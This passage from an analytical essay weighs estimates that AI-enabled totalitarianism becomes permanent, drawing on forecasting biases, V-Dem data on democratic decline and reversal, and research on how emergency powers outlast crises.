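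The revision is a better guide to the estimate's reliability than doubling and halving the inputs. The earlier total is about one-thirteenth of the figure we get by halving every input in the later version, even though the earlier version set no time limit on when the AI system might appear. Much of the change came from redefining the steps. The earlier version counted only a state that gets decisive AI first, while the later one counts any leader or group that tries to entrench its rule.

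Verbal summaries can hide changes of this size. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), a newsletter item about the article, Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%", which fits both versions. The figure 0.3% can also confuse readers who compare the versions, because in the earlier one it was the chance that a totalitarian regime gains unprecedented power (10% × 3%), before accounting for permanence.

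### Caplan's 5%

The economist Bryan Caplan had published a much higher number sixteen years earlier. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He admitted that the answer involved guesswork, but in a post for Econlib (2008) he called such an order "probably more likely than most people think".

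Caplan also said how his estimate should change with circumstances, in a passage that Clare quotes. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, the estimate falls to 3% if reproductive freedom prevails, and rises to 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively.

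Caplan's figures about countries imply a chain of two steps. A world government leaves no other independent countries, so nearly all of his 5% must come from futures in which the number of countries falls to one. Since 20% × 25% = 5%, he must have given those futures about a 20% chance. A reader who thinks a single country is half as likely as that, but accepts the 25%, would get a total of about 2.5%.

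The gap between the conditional probabilities of 0.1% and 25% can't by itself establish a case against political unification. The number of countries might fall to one because a totalitarian state has conquered all the others. Unification would then be a result of totalitarian expansion, so it wouldn't show that peaceful mergers are dangerous. An earlier profile by 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan does argue against merging nation states into larger unions, partly because fear of global dangers might lead such unions to adopt mass surveillance.

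To compare Caplan's estimate with Clare's, we can spread Caplan's 5% evenly over ten centuries. A constant risk r per century satisfies (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.95, so r is about 0.5%. We shouldn't treat the two estimates as agreeing, even though 0.5% looks close to Clare's 0.3%.

The constant rate is one problem, because both writers connect the risk to new technology, which won't arrive at an even pace over a thousand years. If half of Caplan's risk falls in the century when transformative AI appears, the risk in that century is about 2.5%, eight times Clare's figure.

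Caplan and Clare also estimate different events. Caplan's regime has to rule the world but only needs to last a thousand years, whereas Clare's has to entrench itself indefinitely. The earlier 80,000 Hours profile described Caplan's estimate as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and objected that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. The objection is fair, but Caplan had not assumed that the regime would be permanent.

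### All of the future or part of it

Clare describes four routes to stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian state could use AI to dominate the world. Countries could hand power to international institutions that totalitarian actors then capture. Someone in a democracy could use AI to dismantle it. Finally, a government could entrench itself in one large country with technology that it bought, copied or stole.

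Clare thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by controlling one powerful country. Yet the last step of the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime that is content to hold its own territory needs that advantage over domestic opponents, but it may need only enough weapons to deter other countries from invading. If "rivals" includes other states, the 0.3% estimate leaves out this route.

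Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future, but thinks control of a substantial fraction is considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, especially if we include regimes with a fanatical ideology that are not strictly totalitarian. Clare expects most other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for them. Althaus replies that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. Autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of world output, so a "naive extrapolation" would give them that share of the future.

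The extrapolation deserves to be called naive. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, and it assumes that none of them ever reforms, which is most of what anyone estimating the probability of *stable* totalitarianism has to establish. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that today's autocratic partners share no ideology and may drift apart once their common opponent retreats. Althaus answered that a shared hatred of Western democracy could hold them together. That is possible, but an alliance that lasts a few decades is weak evidence of what would happen over centuries.

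Even so, Althaus is right about the logic. By the entailment rule, control of part of the future must be at least as likely as control of all of it. The expected loss can also be as large. With invented figures, a 2% chance of losing a fifth of humanity's future works out to 0.4%, slightly more than a 0.3% chance of losing all of it. 80,000 Hours has since given the wider problem more attention. Its *Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar in 2025, calls AI-enabled concentration of power "among the most pressing issues in the world". This doesn't revise the 0.3%, since power can become extremely concentrated without a totalitarian regime.

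| Estimate | Event | When it begins | How long it lasts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, earlier version | A totalitarian state with a decisive lead in AI entrenches itself | No limit | Perpetually | 0.003% |
| Clare, later version | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | Indefinitely | 0.3% |
| Caplan | A totalitarian government rules the world | Within a thousand years | A thousand years or more | 5% |
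| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a substantial fraction of the future | No limit | Indefinitely | Perhaps above 1% |

### Why detail makes a story convincing

When a writer lists each step in a chain, readers can at least see which probabilities the writer multiplied. A story doesn't show them this, and people tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail. Psychologists call this mistake, which breaks the entailment rule, the conjunction fallacy.

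The best-known demonstration with political forecasts is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Both groups chose from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion, more than three times as high.

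The effect was smaller on other questions. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Among 245 Canadian students, those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a probability of 2.2%, while those asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood gave it 3.1%.

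Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a stated cause makes people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland, for example, would quite probably have led to a break in relations. People then fail to lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that no invasion happens. Readers of the surveillance story in *Freedom in Security* could easily make the same mistake. Permanent surveillance seems a likely response to years of mass terror attacks, so the whole story can seem likely even to someone who doubts that the attacks will come.

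Adding a motive can similarly make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and asked 171 students to rank possible findings of a police investigation. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Scenario writers regularly supply motives, often for good reasons, since a future in which nobody has a reason to act is hard to believe. But specifying a motive excludes every future in which people do the same thing for some other reason.

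One reasonable objection to the Poland result is that different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a real danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case the 0.14% was too low and the 0.47% may have been about right. The two averages are still inconsistent, but the remedy would then be to think of more ways relations could break down, rather than to distrust the detailed version.

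This objection doesn't work when the same people judge both outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Only 25% made the error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The rate dropped to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

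The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later built a broader criticism on findings of this kind. He argued that many supposed biases disappear when questions use frequencies, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the health survey, the change of wording removed most but not all of the errors, which is enough to make it worth using. A rater could imagine 1,000 versions of the next thirty years and estimate how many of them have emergency surveillance that becomes permanent, then how many of those also have courts and elections that stop constraining the government. These imaginary versions give no new evidence about politics, but they make it much harder to rate the extreme outcome as more likely than the mild one.

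Detail can also distort experts' judgement when they consider several alternatives at once. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001, online 2017) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly gone another way. Imagining alternatives weakened these convictions but also made the experts' probabilities inconsistent. In an exercise on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts judged the chance that it would end violently, and also the chances of several specific violent endings. The chances of the specific endings added up to well over the chance they gave for any violent ending, and adding the chance of a peaceful ending brought the total to well over 100%.

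A writer who wants to avoid overlooking routes to dictatorship can't just list as many as possible and add up the ratings. If the writer rates each route too high because its story is vivid, the total will be too high. The writer can easily catch this by checking the total against a separate estimate of the probability that *none* of the routes will happen.

### Why a long chain can give too low a number

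Multiplication can produce the opposite error, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes someone who lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small one. This method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that happen.

Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. Trump had passed four by late March 2016. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance, but Yudkowsky notes that prediction markets gave 75% to Trump, who went on to win the nomination.

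A win doesn't prove that a low forecast was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that Silver's might have been reasonable in advance. The 50% figures for the last two stages are weaker. Silver should have estimated them on the assumption that Trump had already passed four difficult tests, and a candidate who does that is probably much stronger than forecasters had believed.

The same applies to Clare's steps. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two views, one that AI helps rulers a great deal, which would double all three of Clare's inputs, and one that it helps them little, which would halve them. The overall risk is then the average of 2.5% and 0.04%, or about 1.3%. If the analyst instead averages the inputs first, to get 31%, 31% and 6%, and then multiplies them, the result is 0.6%, less than half the correct answer. This result is too low because if entrenchment becomes possible, the view that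 AI helps rulers a great deal is probably right, so attempts and successes are more likely too.

Correlation can also lower the risk. If the technology spreads quickly, several rival states may be able to use it, and each would obstruct the others. A visible danger may also make people prepare. Clare's 5% estimate is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to make a large effort to stop anyone who tries.

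People also dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step chain more than about 11%, even if every step is nearly certain. Clare's chain has only three steps, so this problem matters less there than for a detailed political scenario.

Leaving out other routes affects Clare's estimate more. A chain gives the probability of one path, or of a group of paths that share the same steps. The earlier version required a decisive AI system and a state that was totalitarian or became so. One reader asked whether the regime needed a decisive lead at the start, and whether it might begin as a democracy or even a company. The 3% step already covered a democracy that invents the system and then turns totalitarian, but it did not mention companies. The later version counts any leader or group, which can include a company's leaders. If each of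 the four routes had a separate 0.3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 1.2%, although this sum is only as good as the ratings behind it, for the reason Tetlock and Lebow found.

An estimate is not fallacious just because it has several steps. Yudkowsky criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied, in a response that appears with *The multiple stage fallacy*, that every figure in it was already conditional on the earlier steps. To show that a product is too low, a critic has to name the input that should be higher or the route that is missing. Althaus did this for Clare's estimate by pointing to partial control.

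### Missing background conditions

Some researchers doubt that such figures are useful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 publications, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and screened the abstracts and full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

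Calculations of probabilities and dates appear throughout this literature. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that building on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Turchin gives a 5% chance that human-level AI will arrive within a few years. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers like these carry "an aura of perceived objectivity and trustworthiness" and give authority to the people who produce them. A reader may accept a precise-looking figure for an event that nobody knows how to model.

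The history of Clare's estimate gives this worry some support. The earlier article gave a precise figure, "1 in 30,000", which Clare soon multiplied by a hundred. But readers could challenge that figure only because Clare had set out the steps behind it. If the article had said only that stable totalitarianism was very unlikely, nobody could have asked whether the regime really needs a decisive lead in AI from the outset, or whether it could begin as a company. Numbers can mislead people who see only the total, which is a reason to publish the inputs beside it.

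Bareis and colleagues' other criticism seems more damaging. They found that almost none of the papers discuss the material, institutional and economic conditions that their futures depend on, such as investment, access to chips and data centres, or the political climate. The papers treat AI as if it improves by itself, apart from the companies and governments that build it. A probability from such a paper is conditional on background assumptions that the paper doesn't state.

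The review covers AI that escapes human control rather than AI that helps people rule, and it excludes books and websites, where Caplan and Clare published. Its findings therefore don't apply directly to their work. Clare discusses many relevant conditions, including the strength of international institutions, the spread of AI technology and the willingness of other states to resist, but doesn't mention them in the calculation. A reader who expects several competing companies to have similarly strong AI systems can't tell whether the 5% already allows for that or should be lower.

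## Do trends towards authoritarian rule continue or reverse?

Martin gave Freedom in Security a low score because it requires extrapolating present trends to an extreme. Extrapolating means inferring a future state by assuming that a present trend, or its causes, will continue. Anyone who extrapolates from today's politics to a permanent surveillance state is claiming that the trend is real, that its causes will persist, and that it will continue to an extreme instead of levelling off. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. For example, a country can lose press freedom for ten years and then vote the government out, or it can lose press freedom permanently without ever coming close to totalitarian rule.

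The claims about centralisation or securitisation are hard to test directly because few researchers have measured either across many countries for long. Data on democracy are much better, with estimates for many countries going back to 1789, so democratic decline is a reasonable substitute. It is imperfect because a government can expand surveillance a great deal before its country's democracy score changes.

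### Is the decline real?

The largest dataset comes from V-Dem, the institute whose count of autocracies Clare cited. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The report uses "autocratisation" for any substantial move away from democracy, whether the country starts as a democracy or a dictatorship. In 2005, 12 countries were autocratising and 27 were democratising. In 2025, 44 were autocratising and 18 were democratising.

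To find these episodes, V-Dem scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1 every year. A possible episode starts when the score changes by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the total change exceeds 0.1, because smaller changes could be noise.

The size of the decline depends on how we average. If every country counts equally, the mean score for liberal democracy (which covers courts, civil liberties and checks on the executive as well as elections) has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak, to about its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak, to its 1978 level. India explains much of the difference. The share of people living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025, and India's reclassification as an autocracy accounts for roughly 18 of those 24 percentage points. Population weighting is the right choice for measuring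 how many people have lost rights, but equal weighting is better for estimating how likely a given government is to become less democratic, since India is only one of 179 cases.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, in a commentary printed in the same volume, call some of its conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". They point out that between 2024 and 2025 the liberal democracy score changed by a statistically significant amount in only four of 179 countries. One was the United States, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest annual drop in its history. But slow changes are hard to detect in a single year. Over the ten years to 2025, scores fell significantly in 48 countries and rose in 15.

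A more basic doubt is whether the scores themselves are reliable. V-Dem relies heavily on experts, who rate things like how hard a government tries to censor the media, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. Objective indicators instead record facts that any two people could check and agree on, such as whether the governing party lost an election and accepted defeat. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng surveyed objective indicators in 2023 and found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade.

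Expert ratings could show democracy declining while objective indicators stay flat for two reasons. Experts who keep reading that democracy is in crisis may give a country a 2 where they would once have given it a 3, even though nothing there has changed. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators miss, such as steering state advertising to friendly newspapers. The decline is real only under the second explanation, but flat objective indicators are consistent with both.

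V-Dem researchers were among those who replied. Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that whether democracy is backsliding depends on what we take it to include, and that every measure trades breadth against the risk of bias. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* to test for bias by using observable facts to predict expert scores, then comparing the predictions with the scores experts gave. This check is useful, but a gap could still come from either overly pessimistic experts or repression too subtle for the observable facts to capture.

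*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supports Little and Meng's position and argues that early warnings of decline mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a retreat. V-Dem's own count supports this for the early period, since the number of democracies kept rising until it reached 95 in 2016. It has since fallen by eight, but that fall is smaller than the uncertainty in the 2025 count, which could be from 74 to 95 depending on how borderline cases are classified.

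The two camps are closer than the exchange suggests. According to V-Dem's principal investigators, the average quality of elections has not fallen over the past decade in countries that still hold them regularly. The losses are in freedom of expression and organisation, and more recently in whether elected officials govern at all, because soldiers have seized power in several Sahel countries and in Myanmar. Coups are easy to verify, so the real dispute is about civil liberties, where objective indicators are scarce and the mood of experts could matter most.

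The decline in democracy seems most likely to be real, moderate when measured by the number of countries affected, and uneven across institutions. The surveillance scenario also begins with a decline in civil liberties, which makes it harder to rate.

### Do the causes persist?

A real trend towards authoritarian rule can still reverse. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) defines a "U-turn" as a period of autocratisation that leads within five years into a connected period of democratisation. Of the 198 episodes of autocratisation it identifies between 1900 and 2023, 102 (52%) became U-turns. The share rises to 73% for the last 30 years. About 90% of U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or raised it higher.

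These figures include dictatorships that became harsher and then somewhat milder, so they are less reassuring for democracies than they look. Thailand, for example, is on V-Dem's current list of U-turns although it was an autocracy throughout. V-Dem Institute's *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025) covers only the 99 declines that began in democracies. Roughly 80% led to a breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy. In 46% of cases democracy broke down and then returned, on average within five years of the start of the decline. Only nine democracies stopped a decline before breakdown, eight of them in the last 30 years, so most recoveries came after a period of authoritarian rule.

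The 80% figure is the chance of breakdown once a decline is already substantial. An episode enters the data only after a country has lost more than 0.1 on the scale, so a government that tries to pack a court, fails and loses the next election may never appear. The figure is therefore much too high as an estimate of the chance of breakdown after a first alarming law. Since 1994, 54% of democracies have had no substantial decline.

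*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) uses a narrower definition and gets a bleaker result. It looks at democratic backsliding, meaning gradual erosion under elected governments, and finds that only four of the 25 countries that have experienced it since 1990 reversed the decline. It counts countries instead of episodes, and leaves out coups and dictatorships that became more repressive. Its definition is also the closest to Freedom in Security, in which elected governments erode democracy step by step.

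Of the countries that have gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to hold their regained level of democracy for five years. This is a demanding standard, since a country can slip a little and remain a democracy, but what happened to some earlier successes suggests that relapse is a real problem. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* names eight countries that V-Dem researchers presented as examples of reversed autocratisation a few years ago: Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. In the 2026 data, Moldova and Slovenia are autocratising again, Zambia is back among the autocracies, and Bolivia is still recovering.

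Many declines stop without reversing, an outcome that forecasters miss if they consider only further decline and recovery. Eleven episodes dropped off V-Dem's list of ongoing declines in the 2026 edition. In four countries (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea), the change was good news for democracy. Five others stalled at a lower level, and the remaining two, Sierra Leone and Sudan, hover around the threshold. Russia and Türkiye have also left the list, because their rulers had finished building stable autocracies.

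Hungary is the most important recent case. Its democracy score has fallen further than that of any other country whose current decline followed a stable period, and V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. The V-Dem Institute brief had warned that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years, with Bolivia as the one possible exception. But Viktor Orbán lost power in 2026 after governing for 16 years. According to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), his successor, Péter Magyar, is using a constitutional majority and high public trust to dismantle the system Orbán built. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges that the government is making energetic progress despite occasional stumbles.

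It's too early to call this a full recovery. *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) describes loyalists still in office, including, as of June, the president, and a government that has to undo the damage quickly without breaking constitutional rules itself. The ten-year warning was about returning to the earlier level of democracy, which Hungary has not yet shown it can do, although it has shown that voters can remove an entrenched government well after the ten-year mark. Both sides of the measurement dispute can cite the case. Little and Meng's supporters can say that an incumbent who loses and leaves was never as autocratic as the experts thought, and V-Dem's can answer that the opposition can sometimes win an unfair election.

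Most modern democratic declines are caused by a particular leader or party dismantling democratic institutions, and elections can remove that cause. Countries tend to recover when opposition parties unite, courts hold out and voters get a chance to remove the government within one electoral cycle, about four to six years. In the surveillance scenario, governments are responding to terrorist attacks, which don't stop when a new party takes office. If the opposition also supports the surveillance, it continues even after the government loses an election. The record of democratic U-turns therefore probably overstates the chance of reversal in that scenario, and the history of emergency powers is a closer comparison.

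### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters can also go wrong by forgetting that people react. Martin warns about this error, which the philosopher Stefan Schubert named "sleepwalk bias" in a 2016 essay, *Sleepwalk Bias, Self-Defeating Predictions and Existential Risk*. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent revolution. Others predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would fail en masse at the start of 2000. In such cases a catastrophe may have been possible, but people worked to prevent it.

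Schubert suggests two reasons for the bias. First, extending a trend line is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to the trend. Second, writers often fail to distinguish predictions (what they would bet on) from warnings (what would happen if nobody acted). A prediction of disaster may also motivate people more than a conditional warning does, in which case making the prediction reduces the chance of the disaster.

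About four in five substantial democratic declines end in breakdown, so people do not always wake up to the danger in time. The computer bug was easier to deal with because companies could see the deadline and agreed on the fault, and everyone with the power to fix it wanted it fixed. When a government is weakening the courts, the people best placed to stop the process are the ones running it. The government's supporters may also deny that anything is wrong, and its opponents may be divided.

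Freedom in Security raises a further difficulty because its surveillance state arises from the public seeing the danger of terrorism and demanding action. Correcting for sleepwalk bias makes the mass attacks less likely, since people will try to prevent them, but it also makes a strong government response more likely if attacks do occur. A rater needs to know whether people respond to the danger of surveillance as readily as to the danger of terrorism. They could easily respond less, since an attack happens on a particular day and privacy is mostly lost gradually.

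### How often does decline reach the extreme?

Of the 44 countries autocratising in 2025, 28 were democracies when their decline began. Nord and colleagues report that democracy has broken down in 15 of them. Most of the 15 are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections under unfair conditions. Only four, or one in seven of the 28, have become closed autocracies, where voters cannot choose their rulers in multiparty elections. Burkina Faso and Niger became closed autocracies through military coups rather than by the gradual, legal path in Martin's story. Some of the 28 declines are recent and may go further.

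V-Dem has no category for totalitarian rule, so we have to count cases by hand. Germany after 1933 is the clear example of a democracy that became totalitarian. Fascist Italy and Czechoslovakia after the communist takeover of 1948 are arguable, because the regime's control was less complete or democracy was already compromised. So between one and three of the 99 declines from democracy since 1900 ended in totalitarian rule, or about 1% to 3%. The count is crude, but an estimate of 20% or 30% would need a strong argument that the future will differ from the past.

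These proportions support Martin's remark about weak forms of the surveillance story, though those forms don't include the extreme one. Substantial declines often end democracy, but they fairly rarely end multiparty elections and very rarely lead to totalitarian rule.

The present wave of declines fits the same pattern. The *Democracy Report* calls it worse than the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. According to a summary by Re: Russia, a website that covers Russian politics, V-Dem's founding director Staffan Lindberg nevertheless observes that the wave is moving more slowly than the declines of the twentieth century and usually stops short of their consolidation and violence. The two assessments are compatible, because a wave can affect more countries than any before it while doing less damage in each.

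There are reasons to adjust the estimate for the Western democracies in Martin's scenario. Long experience of democracy and strong courts make breakdown less likely, and V-Dem still classifies every country in Western Europe and North America as a democracy. But *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that democracies have become substantially less resilient since the end of the Cold War. The speed of American democracy's decline in 2025 is another reason not to assume that old democracies are safe from breakdown.

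History teaches us almost nothing about stable totalitarianism. No totalitarian regime has lasted for centuries, but none could have, because modern totalitarian states have existed for only about a hundred years. The lack of long-lived cases is evidence about how often such regimes arise and fall early, but it can't establish what would happen to one with better tools for staying in power.

### Is democracy a fad?

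*Is Democracy a Fad?*, a 2021 essay by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, treats authoritarian rule as the default and democracy as the departure from it. For most of the history of states, monarchs or narrow elites ruled nearly everywhere. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries, alongside industrialisation. Someone who knew this history but nothing about current politics might expect democracy's recent spread to be temporary.

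Garfinkel adds a causal argument, and the historical one would be weak without it. Industrial economies gave ordinary people leverage because rulers needed educated workers and large numbers of soldiers, who could strike, rebel or refuse orders. If machines come to do most work, including that of soldiers and police, rulers will depend much less on public cooperation. The conditions that made democracy common would then be gone, and democracy might decline as a result.

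The argument depends on which feature of industrial society caused democracy to spread. If it spread because people became richer and better educated, automation could strengthen it by making them richer still. Scholars have debated the cause for decades, and countries are not independent cases, since they copied their neighbours and great powers imposed their own systems on others.

Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can collect large revenues without much labour from their citizens. The Gulf monarchies are rich and among the most autocratic countries in the world. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected assembly in 2024. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil and is now one of V-Dem's three highest-scoring democracies. This suggests that existing institutions may survive a fall in the value of citizens' labour, although Norway's companies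 and army still need people, unlike those of a fully automated state.

### Which window should a forecaster use?

Garfinkel's argument and V-Dem's figures point to different futures largely because they are based on different historical periods. Extrapolating linearly from each period shows how much the choice matters.

| Window | What happened | If the same change continued |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, by population | The share of people living in democracies fell from 50% to 26% | 2% by 2045, and zero soon after |
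| 20 years, by country | The share of countries rated "free" stayed near 45% | Still about 45% in 2045 |
| 50 years | The number of democracies rose from 36 to 87 | About 107 by 2045 |
| 200 years | The number rose from none, by modern standards, to 87 | About 96 by 2045 |
| 2,000 years | For more than 1,800 years, no country let most of its adults vote | Democracy becomes rare again, at no particular date |

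The first and third rows come from V-Dem. The second uses ratings reported in bne IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*. Those ratings also show the share of "not free" countries rising from 25% to 30%, mainly as the middle group shrank. The first two rows cover the same twenty years but give opposite forecasts, so a forecaster has to justify the choice of measure as well as the time window.

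None of these lines is a serious forecast. The first implies that almost every democracy will collapse within about two decades, which would require the trend to spread from India to dozens of countries with quite different politics. The 50-year line starts in 1975, close to a low point for democracy, so it exaggerates the long-term rise. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia also steepens it by adding new countries to the count. A line starting from the peak of 95 democracies in 2016 falls by nearly one a year, to about 69 by 2045.

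Looking at a longer period of history doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. For most of the past two thousand years, people lived in farming societies with little literacy and slow communications, and the politics of those societies may have little bearing on a modern state. Going back further would change the answer again, since many hunter-gatherer groups made decisions without a permanent ruler. The long record helps predict the future only if the conditions that kept democracy rare are likely to return.

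A forecaster should therefore choose the period in which the causes that matter for the forecast were at work. The last few decades are the natural choice for estimating the chance that a particular European government weakens its courts by 2035, because its parties, media and voters resemble those of the recent cases. The industrial era is more relevant for forecasts of the next century, unless automation ends it. Only someone who already accepts something like Garfinkel's causal argument should give the 2,000-year window much weight, and their main uncertainty is how far AI will break with the past.

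## Do emergency powers and surveillance outlast the emergency?

Freedom in Security depends on a sequence that critics of emergency powers have described for decades. A threat frightens the public, and the government takes exceptional powers. People get used to the powers, officials find other uses for them, and eventually nobody can take them away. A country can go through the first four steps and remain a democracy. Only the fifth turns lasting surveillance into authoritarian rule, which need not be totalitarian.

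### How temporary measures become permanent

The best-known account of why crisis measures last is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. In Econlib's summary, Higgs attributes the growth of the American federal government in the twentieth century mainly to the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. After each crisis, the government gave up much of the power it had gained but never all of it, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect.

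Emergency measures outlast emergencies partly because a crisis attracts people who already wanted something from the government. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) gives the example of American farm lobbies, which had sought subsidies for decades before the Depression. They won them in the Agricultural Adjustment Act, described in its title as a measure to relieve "the existing national economic emergency". Farmers were still receiving subsidies almost 70 years later.

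The ratchet thesis predicts that some of the government growth from a crisis will remain, but not how much. Federal spending rose from about 10% of American GDP in 1940 to more than 40% at the height of the Second World War, then fell to about 11% by 1948. That fits the thesis, although nearly all of the increase was reversed. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, Higgs thought a crisis produces permanent growth only if the ideas of the time favour it. IREF's *And Yet It Grows* describes the cross-country evidence as mixed, and that evidence concerns the size of government and economic regulation rather than surveillance.

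In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), law professor Eugene Volokh examines several ways one decision can make a later one more likely. He uses the term "slippery slope" whenever a decision that someone might support makes it materially more likely that other people will later do something that person opposes.

The first decision may lower the cost of the next. *Slippery Slope June*, The Volokh Conspiracy's blog version of the article, opens with the example of gun registration, which could lead to confiscation because confiscating guns is much cheaper once the police have a list of owners. Similarly, a city that installs cameras to catch speeding drivers has already paid for most of a system that could recognise faces.

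A law can also change attitudes, because people without firm views often take existing law as a guide to what is acceptable. After twenty years of legal phone tapping, a law that lets the police read emails may look like a routine update. Small steps can escape notice, too. A government that wants phone companies to keep customers' records for two years instead of six months may meet less resistance if it adds three months at a time.

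Finally, a decision can shift political power. In Volokh's example, immigrants who are not citizens get the vote and may then elect politicians who favour more immigration, which could add more such voters. An expanded surveillance agency gains staff, contractors and allies in parliament who will argue for its budget, though it doesn't add voters.

Volokh's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022) describes another mechanism especially relevant to surveillance, in which passing a law creates support for enforcing it more intrusively. Its example is a choice between legal marijuana, a lightly enforced ban and a ban enforced with intrusive searches. Suppose that 35% of voters want no ban, 25% want a light one and 40% want a strict one. A ban then passes with 65% of the vote. But suppose that 15% of voters opposed the ban but also dislike seeing laws ignored, so they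 support strict enforcement once the ban exists. Strict enforcement then wins by 55% to 45%. Voters who wanted a light ban may have preferred no ban to this result, and had they foreseen it, they could have helped defeat the ban by 60% to 40%. Similarly, people who opposed a law on reading private messages might later support restrictions on encryption because the law achieves little without them.

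These mechanisms show how one decision could lead to another, but the later decision may remain unlikely even if the first makes it more likely. If gun registration raises the chance of confiscation from 1% to 3%, it is a slippery slope by Volokh's definition, but confiscation still probably won't happen. It's also easy to see a slippery slope where there isn't one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that a measure to keep minors away from cigarette machines was no "slippery slope" to a ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later enacted such a ban. The prediction was wrong, but the first measure may not have caused the second, since growing hostility to smoking could explain both.

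### Do states of emergency erode democracy?

About 90% of constitutions contain rules for states of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, and governments use them often. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance under a state of emergency would be 7%, so it would still probably avoid erosion. Erosion here means a decline in a country's democratic attributes, which is much milder than a collapse into dictatorship. The estimate is also somewhat unstable. The first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years and reported an increase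 of 59%.

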